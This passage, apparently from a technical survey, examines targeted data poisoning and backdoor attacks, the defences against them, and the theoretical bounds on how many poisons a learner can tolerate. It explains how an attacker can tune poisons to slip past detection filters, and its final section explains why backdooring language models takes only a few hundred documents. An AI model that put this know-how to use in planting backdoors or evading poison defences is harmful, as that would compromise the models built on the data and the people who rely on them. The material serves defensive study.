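It then adds random noise scaled by C and a chosen multiplier σ. With C = 4 and σ = 0.1, the ratio fell from 7.46 to 1.14.

Hong and colleagues first tested feature collision with a single poison against victims who retrained an existing network. The attacker had up to 100 candidate poisons for each target, and the attack counted as successful if any of them worked at any point during retraining. On CIFAR-10, strong clipping reduced success from 50% to 21%, but the network lost 48% of its accuracy. A setting with added noise gave the same success rate with a 15% loss. These losses are relative, so a 15% loss would take a network from 80% accuracy to 68%. The defence did better on simple pictures of clothes, where clipping alone reduced success to 1.33% with a 4% loss.

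An attacker can defeat clipping by using more poisons, because five clipped gradients pointing the same way have five times the effect of one. In tests on customer purchase records, attacks with several poisons succeeded at least 94.67% of the time at every clipping limit. Stronger clipping only raised the average number of poisons needed from 1.08 to 5.43. Adding enough noise cut the success rate to 7.14%, but it also reduced the linear classifier's accuracy by three quarters. Hong and colleagues point out that the noise stays the same size while the clean gradients shrink during training, so the noise eventually outweighs the gradients the network still needs to learn from.

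"Witches' Brew", which introduced gradient matching, found a similar trade-off. With ρ = 1% and ε = 16, pushing the attack's success below 15% lowered the victim's accuracy by over 20%. But the defense clipped the gradient of each whole batch rather than that of each example, so a poison could still outweigh the clean images in its batch. Clipping each example's gradient might have protected the victim better at the same level of noise.

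*Witches' Brew* also tests an attacker who knows the noise level. While making the poisons, she applies the same clipping and fresh noise to their gradients, so that they still work under those conditions. The paper describes this simple change as a good baseline counter-attack. It concludes that noisy training was the only existing defence that even partly worked, but that it lowered accuracy too much on CIFAR-10 and would be harder still to use on ImageNet. The paper recommends securing the sources of the data instead.

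### Training the network to resist poisons

Adversarial training, normally a defence against evasion, also protects against some poisons. Peri and colleagues found that it stopped 98.6% of the Convex Polytope attacks that had succeeded before, but it lowered accuracy from about 94% to 85.2%, a large loss for a victim who isn't worried about evasion.

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, adapted the method to poisoning. For each batch, the victim randomly picks some images as practice poisons and uses the rest as practice targets. It gives the targets a wrong label, the most common one among the practice poisons, and alters the poisons with five steps of gradient matching to push the network towards that label. The network then trains on both groups with their correct labels, so it learns to classify the targets correctly despite the poisons.

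The victim takes only five steps, where an attacker would use 250, but it can calculate them on the network's current weights, which the attacker never has. The victim doesn't need verified clean data or knowledge of the real target, but it must choose in advance the largest ε it wants to withstand, and it must simulate an attack on every batch.

Geiping and colleagues argue that some strong forms of augmentation are special cases of this defence. Two examples are *mixup*, which trains a network on blends of two images, similar to the faint overlays Shafahi and colleagues used for their poisons, and *cutout*, which blanks out part of an image.

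The inventors of training on simulated poisons report that it withstands adaptive attacks and reduces accuracy less than DP-SGD or ordinary adversarial training. Several of them had also invented the gradient matching attack, so they knew how to attack their own defence, but they had less reason than an outsider to keep looking for an attack that breaks it.

Yang and colleagues designed EPIC as a defence that needs less computation. It aims to remove the few poisons that a gradient-matching attack depends on when the victim trains from scratch. Each of these effective poisons starts from a different base image, and its gradient moves towards the target's along its own path. For part of training, its gradient therefore differs from those of the other poisons and of the clean images in its class. EPIC repeatedly picks representative examples in each class and assigns every other example to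 the representative with the most similar gradient. If a representative has no other examples assigned to it, EPIC treats it as isolated and drops it from training.

Dropping the images with the highest loss or the lowest confidence worked much worse, because it removed mostly clean images. Yang and colleagues report that EPIC is 6.9 times as fast as training on simulated poisons, with similar accuracy and protection. They assume an attacker who knows the defence, but the main attacks they describe, such as gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope, are not designed to keep poisons from becoming isolated.

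### Several defences against the same poisons

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with earlier defences on the same poisoned datasets. These are their results for gradient matching on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons and ε = 16. Meta-Sift picks out a clean subset of the data, but they used it in reverse to discard the 1,000 most suspicious images.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy | Poisons removed | Clean images removed |
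|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 94.9% | – | – |
| SAGE | 5% | 89.9% | 480 | 417 |
| Deep k-NN | 10% | 90.1% | 39 | 186 |
| EPIC | 5% | 87.9% | 60 | 20,115 |
| Meta-Sift | 40% | 89.5% | 51 | 949 |

With 20 trials per row, success rates of 5% and 10% correspond to one and two successful attacks, which is too small a difference to rank the best three defences by protection. They differ far more in how much data they discard. EPIC dropped about 41% of the clean images but only 12% of the poisons, so removing the same number of images at random would have caught over three times as many poisons. If Yang and colleagues are right that about 40 of the 500 poisons make the attack succeed, EPIC and Deep k-NN may each have caught mainly those.

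Deep k-NN removed only 225 of 50,000 images, yet accuracy fell by almost 5 points. Losing so few images can't plausibly do that much damage, so the defended networks may have trained under different settings from the undefended one. Those settings could also have weakened the attack. Training a network after removing 225 images at random would show how much of the protection comes from the filter, but Han and colleagues report no such control.

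With a known extractor and ε = 16, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in every trial without a defence, in three of 20 against EPIC, and in none against SAGE or Deep k-NN. Accuracy fell by less than one point in each case.

Deep k-NN detected far fewer feature-collision poisons here than in 2019, 85 of 500 at ε = 16. The earlier poisons contained a faint copy of the target and had no strict pixel bound, so they could move deep into the target's class. Under a tighter bound, many poisons probably stay near their own class, where a filter based on neighbours would not remove them. They are also less effective there, and the attack succeeded only 25% of the time without any defence.

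### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who expects an undefended victim has no reason to make her poisons withstand a filter or random noise. A defence can therefore stop her by interfering with some detail that she could easily have changed. To learn whether the defence stops anything more, a researcher has to include it in the attacker's optimisation. Geiping and colleagues point out that any score A that a filter uses to recognise suspicious images also tells the attacker what to avoid. She can minimise

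> L_adv(x_t, y_adv; θ(X_p)) + λ · A(X_p)

where λ sets how much success she is willing to trade for concealment. They cite work from 2018 by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, who broke several filters by designing poisons to evade them.

A targeted attack can sometimes evade a defence simply because its goal differs from that of an indiscriminate attack. An early defence called RONI discards training examples that lower a model's accuracy. According to Hong and colleagues, it stopped some indiscriminate attacks but failed against the targeted attack by Suciu and colleagues. Poisons that change the model's label for a single target need not lower its accuracy.

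The augmentation tests in *Witches' Brew* are the clearest measurement of how much an attacker gains by adapting to a defence. Against an attacker who ignored it, augmentation looked like a good defence with no loss of accuracy, but it stopped few attacks once the attacker simulated it.

Researchers who study evasion had a similar experience. Peri and colleagues describe how Athalye and colleagues defeated most of the defences that hid a network's gradients, in some cases reducing accuracy on altered inputs almost to zero. The defences had stopped attacks that followed the gradient directly, but the new attacks approximated it.

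SAGE has not yet been tested this way. Han and colleagues expect an attacker to have trouble calculating how suspicious her poisons look, because she may not have the feature extractor and can't know which images the victim will verify. They are more concerned that SAGE relies on poisons resembling one another. An attacker could make hers more varied, so that two confirmed poisons would reveal little about the rest. Each poison might then be less effective, and Han and colleagues leave measuring how much this would lower her success rate to future work.

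## What theory allows and what experiments show

Even a test with an adaptive attacker covers only the attacks people have thought of, while a proof can cover every possible attack. Learning theorists have calculated how much harm an attacker who knows the target can do to the best possible learner, and other researchers have built defences that provide a certificate with each prediction.

### An attacker with unlimited skill

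Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, give the attacker far more power than any experiment does. She sees the whole training set and the target, has unlimited computing power, and may replace a fraction ρ of the N training examples with anything she likes, including wrongly labelled ones. Any wrong label for the target counts as a success. The learner's risk is the share of targets on which she can succeed:

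> risk = Pr[some change to at most ρN training examples makes the learner misclassify x_t]

Gao and colleagues proved that a victim can keep this risk low if the number of poisons grows more slowly than the training set. For example, an attacker who controls √N of N training examples controls 1% of 10,000 examples but only 0.1% of a million. With enough data, the victim can bring the risk arbitrarily close to zero.

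If ρ stays fixed, more data doesn't help in the same way. Suppose the data lie on two circles, one directly above the other, with every point on the upper one labelled "dog" and every point on the lower one "fish". A level plane halfway between the circles separates the classes. The attacker picks a target on the upper circle and relabels the training examples in a short arc around it as fish. She also relabels the diametrically opposite arc of the lower circle as dog. A tilted plane through the point midway between the circles' centres now fits all the data.

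A learner that can learn any such plane accurately from clean data will learn the tilted one and misclassify the target, because the poisoned data look exactly like clean data for which the tilted plane is correct. With a large enough training set, the attacker can do this for any point on either circle, however short the arcs. For such a learner, the risk approaches 100% at any fixed ρ, even 0.01%.

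The result is different when the attacker has no particular target. According to Gao and colleagues, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz showed in 2002 that a learner can then keep its error roughly in proportion to ρ. Gao and colleagues also attacked ordinary classifiers, from nearest-neighbour methods to convolutional networks, and found that the more accurate ones tended to be more vulnerable. They suggest that models that memorise their data are easier to mislead. Neither a penalty on large weights nor dropout helped.

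### The best achievable risk

The two-circles result applies to learners whose error on clean data shrinks towards zero. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) showed that a learner that accepts a small error on clean data can do much better. The paper assumes two classes and no noise, meaning that some rule available to the learner labels every clean example correctly. The lowest risk that any learner can guarantee is then of order d·ρ, where d is the VC dimension of the set of available rules.

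The *VC dimension* is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For rules that divide a plane with a straight line, it is 3. Three points that don't lie on one line have eight possible labellings, and some line produces each of them. Any four points have at least one labelling that no line produces. For example, no line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. For flat boundaries in a space of m dimensions, the VC dimension is m + 1.

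To show that a risk of order d·ρ is achievable, Hanneke and colleagues split the training set into 7ρN parts, train a classifier on each part and take a majority vote. With 50,000 examples and ρ = 1%, this gives 3,500 parts of about 14 examples each. The attacker's 500 poisoned examples can affect at most 500 parts, or one seventh of the total. The proof uses a bound of one sixth to allow for rounding.

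A learning method from 1994 guarantees that a classifier trained on a clean part errs with probability at most 7dρ. The chance that a sixth or more of the classifiers err on the same target is at most six times this, or 42dρ. Otherwise, fewer than a sixth err without any poisoning and at most another sixth have trained on a poison, so the vote is correct.

For the other direction, they construct a task on which no learner can do better. They take d points that the rules can label in every way and choose the labels at random, so that one point's label reveals nothing about another's. One point supplies most of the data, and each of the others supplies a share of only ρ/2. Such a rare point appears ρN/2 times on average, so at least half the time it appears no more than ρN times. The attacker can then rewrite the label on every copy, and the learner has no other evidence about that point. Multiplying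 the probabilities gives a risk of at least dρ/32, up to a cap of 1%:

> min(dρ/32, 1/100) ≤ best guaranteed risk ≤ 42dρ

The victim is worse off when the data are noisy. If the best rule has an error of OPT on clean data, Hanneke and colleagues can guarantee only that the risk is at most a constant times OPT plus a term of order d·ρ. They also prove that for every deterministic learner, there is a task on which an attacker can raise the risk to at least twice OPT. They left open whether randomness would help, and *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) addresses that question.

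### Why the bound is empty for a large network

At ρ = 1%, the upper bound is 42% for d = 1, 84% for d = 2 and 126% for d = 3. A risk can't exceed 100%, so the bound is uninformative at d = 3, the value for a straight line in a plane.

The network that distinguished dogs from fish in the feature-collision experiment had a last layer with 2,048 inputs, which gives d = 2,049. To guarantee a risk below 10% for that layer alone, the victim would need

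> ρ < 0.1 / (42 × 2,049) ≈ 0.0000012

or less than one poison in 860,000 images. The experiment used 1,800 clean images.

For a whole network, the bound may never become useful. If the network can fit every labelling of its N training images, its VC dimension is at least N by definition. With one poisoned image, ρ = 1/N, so the bound is at least 42 × N × 1/N = 42, or 4,200%. Collecting more images doesn't lower the bound as long as the network can still fit every labelling of them.

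The lower bound is hardly more informative. At ρ = 1% it reaches its cap when d = 32. For larger d, it implies only that the attacker can reach 1% of the targets on some task. The points in that task are unrelated and have random labels, whereas CIFAR-10 images of the same class resemble one another. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether an attack on CIFAR-10 will work.

Assumptions about the data narrow the range. Gao and colleagues also studied an ordinary linear classifier on data spread evenly over a sphere in m dimensions, with a true boundary through the centre. Given enough training data, the attacker can reach at most about 5ρ√m of the targets. At ρ = 1%, this bound stays below 100% up to nearly 400 dimensions, compared with two for the worst-case bound. But with 2,048 dimensions, protecting 99% of the targets still requires ρ below about 0.0044%. The features of real photographs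 also don't spread evenly over a sphere.

### Certificates from a vote

The idea of splitting the data, which both groups of theorists used, came from a practical defence. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training set into parts, train one network on each and let the networks vote. To choose an image's part, they add up its pixel values, divide by the number of parts and take the remainder. The choice depends on that image alone, so adding a poison can't move other images to a different part. They also fix the order of the images and the random seed, so that a part with no poisons always produces the same network.

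Suppose a victim divides CIFAR-10 among 250 networks, giving each about 200 images. For one test image, 141 networks vote "ship", 80 vote "frog" and the other 29 vote for various classes. A poison that the attacker inserts lands in one part. At worst it switches one vote from ship to frog, which narrows the gap by two. After 30 poisons the count is at worst 111 to 110, and ship still wins. A 31st could reverse the result. The certificate is therefore

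> ⌊(141 − 80)/2⌋ = 30

The brackets mean rounding down. If ties would go to the runner-up, the formula first subtracts one from the gap, which doesn't change the result here. The victim can compute the certificate from the votes without knowing which images are poisons. It guarantees that up to 30 poisons can't have changed the answer, though the answer may still be wrong for other reasons.

Levine and Feizi count insertions and deletions. Altering an image counts as deleting the original and inserting the new version, which may affect two parts, so a certificate of 30 covers 15 altered images. The lower figure applies to most clean-label attacks on images, because they alter existing pictures.

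The table shows the number of changes against which at least half of the test images could be certified. MNIST is a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. The last column comes from a variant of the defence against attackers who can change labels but not images. Every network in this variant can learn from all the images, and only the labels have to stay separate.

| Dataset | Insertions or deletions | Changed labels |
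|---|---|---|
| MNIST | over 500 | over 600 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | over 300 |
| German traffic signs (43 classes) | 20 | 176 |

On CIFAR-10, nine insertions or deletions cover only four altered images, or ρ = 0.008%. The benchmark attacks on networks trained from scratch alter 500, 125 times as many. The vote might still withstand such an attack, but for a typical test image the victim has no guarantee that it will.

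Using more networks forces the attacker to change more votes, but it doesn't necessarily raise the certificate, because each network then trains on fewer images and weaker networks disagree more often. A network trained on a few hundred examples classifies handwritten digits more accurately than small photographs of animals and vehicles, which probably explains much of the difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10.

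*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method, and *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) cites a further improvement, Run-Off Election, by Rezaei and colleagues.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed a limit on how many poisons any defence can tolerate. Suppose the best possible learner needs n clean examples to classify a particular target reliably, and the victim's training set has N examples. They conjecture that no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisons, up to a constant factor. The intuition is that with N/n poisons in the training set, a random sample of n examples will contain one on average.

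For a target that needs 200 clean images, N/n on CIFAR-10 is 250, so a victim who splits the data into 250 parts gives each network just enough images. If all 250 networks classify the target correctly, the certificate covers about 125 insertions, half of N/n. For a target that needs 5,000 images, the data is enough for only ten networks, and the certificate covers about five insertions. If the conjecture is right, Deep Partition Aggregation is therefore close to the best possible defence, provided the victim has the most data-efficient learner.

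Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for some simple tasks. In one, a perfect feature extractor has already grouped the images by class, and the learner only has to match labels to groups. With k classes, this takes on the order of k examples, and an attacker who poisons on the order of N/k examples defeats every defence. In another, the inputs have nothing in common, so the learner must memorise each label separately.

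They also give a more general argument. Two possible worlds could give the target different labels even though their data differ in only 1% of examples. A learner would need at least around 100 examples to tell the worlds apart, and an attacker could make one look like the other by replacing 1% of the data.

However, 100 is only a minimum, and the true number can be much higher when labels are noisy. Suppose people label a picture "dog" 51% of the time and "cat" 49% of the time. A learner needs about 4,000 labels to identify the majority with 90% probability, so the conjecture would put the limit near one poison in 4,000. But a learner that takes the majority of a very large number of labels can tolerate almost 2% of extra false ones. The ratio between these two limits grows without bound as the split approaches 50:50, so the conjecture seems to require labels with little noise. CIFAR-10's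 labels are much less noisy than those in this example.

The conjecture implies that better learning from small datasets leads to better certificates. Wang and colleagues changed only the data augmentation and doubled the certified robustness of Deep Partition Aggregation on CIFAR-10 with no loss of accuracy, and tripled it on the traffic signs. Doubling Levine and Feizi's figure of nine would give 18 insertions or deletions, or nine altered images.

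The limit also applies to each target separately. A handwritten 1 is easier to learn than an 8, so changing its classification should take more poisons. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that the images that clean networks classify most steadily are usually the hardest to poison.

### Why image attacks use hundreds of poisons

The minimum number of poisons an attack needs lies between the number a certificate covers and the number a successful attack used. On CIFAR-10, the certificate covers four altered images and the attack used 500, but the certificate applies to a vote among many networks, while the attack was on a single ResNet-18, which has no certificate. Attacks on single networks sometimes need far fewer than 500 poisons. MetaPoison occasionally worked with five, and Yang and colleagues found that about 40 of 500 gradient-matching poisons were enough.

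Part of the gap between theory and experiment comes from differences in what the attacker is allowed to do. The proofs have to hold against an attacker who inserts mislabelled copies of the target, which a clean-label attacker can't do. A limit on how much each pixel can change restricts the clean-label attacker further, and Yang and colleagues' tests at ε = 8 and ε = 16 showed that this limit can determine whether 500 poisons are enough.

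The attacker also doesn't know the victim's random starting weights or batch order, whereas in most of the proofs she is allowed to know every random choice the learner makes. Gao and colleagues show that hidden randomness can help when the victim trains on a small random sample that the attacker can't predict. If 500 of 50,000 examples are poisons, a sample of ten contains none of them at least 90% of the time. Ten photographs are far too few to train an image classifier, so this is useful mainly when poisons are extremely rare. Hidden randomness doesn't remove the limit of order d·ρ, because Hanneke and colleagues proved their lower bound for randomised learners too.

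The certificates are conservative because they cover the worst case, in which a single poison switches a network's vote from the leading class to the runner-up. In a part with 200 images, one altered picture is 0.5% of the data, and a clean-label poison will often fail to change the network's answer. An attacker might need several in each part, so the vote may tolerate many more poisons than the certificate guarantees.

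Finally, the proofs assume that the attacker finds the best possible poisons, while real attackers use an approximate search. A longer search alone made gradient matching much more successful. On the benchmark's ResNet-18 trained from scratch, gradient matching often worked and feature collision never did. A failed attack therefore doesn't show that a model is safe, since a victim who had tested only feature collision might have concluded that 500 poisons were harmless.

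Theorists have shown that a few poisons can be enough for a strong attack on some targets. Hanneke and colleagues describe proofs that targeted poisoning can raise the error on a particular target from, say, 1% to 50%. Wang and colleagues cite an attack of this kind that works whenever the attacker would have some real chance of success without poisoning anything. It replaces about √N of the N training examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For CIFAR-10, √N is about 224, which is similar to the number of poisons used in experiments, but the ignored factors could make the number required considerably larger. The proofs also don't provide a practical way to find the poisons for a deep network.

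### Why backdoors can need so few

Backdoors in language models took only 250 documents, a far smaller share of the training data than most image attacks use. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, suggest that the way networks learn features is partly responsible. They analyse a model small enough to solve exactly, a single unit that can respond to the square of a feature as well as to the inputs themselves:

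> f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The data form two overlapping clouds, one for each class. The attacker takes a fraction ρ of one class, shifts those examples a distance α in a fixed direction, and gives them the other class's label. The shift serves as the trigger, and a larger α makes it easier to notice.

Without the squared term, the model is an ordinary linear classifier. Training on the poisons tilts its weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to ρα. A test input with the trigger then moves a distance α in that direction, so the total effect is proportional to ρα². If the feature direction u has adapted to the trigger, the squared term produces an effect proportional to ρα⁴. To keep the effect large enough as ρ falls, the attacker needs

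> α ∝ ρ^(−1/2) without feature learning
>
> α ∝ ρ^(−1/4) with feature learning

If the attacker cuts ρ by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must be 100 times stronger in the first case but ten times stronger in the second. The change in accuracy on clean inputs is proportional to ρ², so it is tiny when ρ is small. Seddik and Seddik also trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and pictures of clothes. The networks that learned features needed a weaker trigger at every ρ they tested.

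They connect this result to the near-constant number of documents, but it explains only part of that finding. Between Souly and colleagues' 600-million-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models, the share of training data that 250 documents represented fell about 22-fold. Under the formula for feature learning, the trigger would have needed to be about 2.2 times stronger, yet the researchers used the same phrase throughout. The analysis also assumes unlimited training data, so it includes the share of poisons but not their number.

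The rarity of the trigger phrase in clean text is probably also a factor. In the hard task that Hanneke and colleagues constructed, the attacker succeeds when she can rewrite all the evidence about a rare input. An attacker who chooses a trigger phrase that nobody else uses has already written all the evidence about it.
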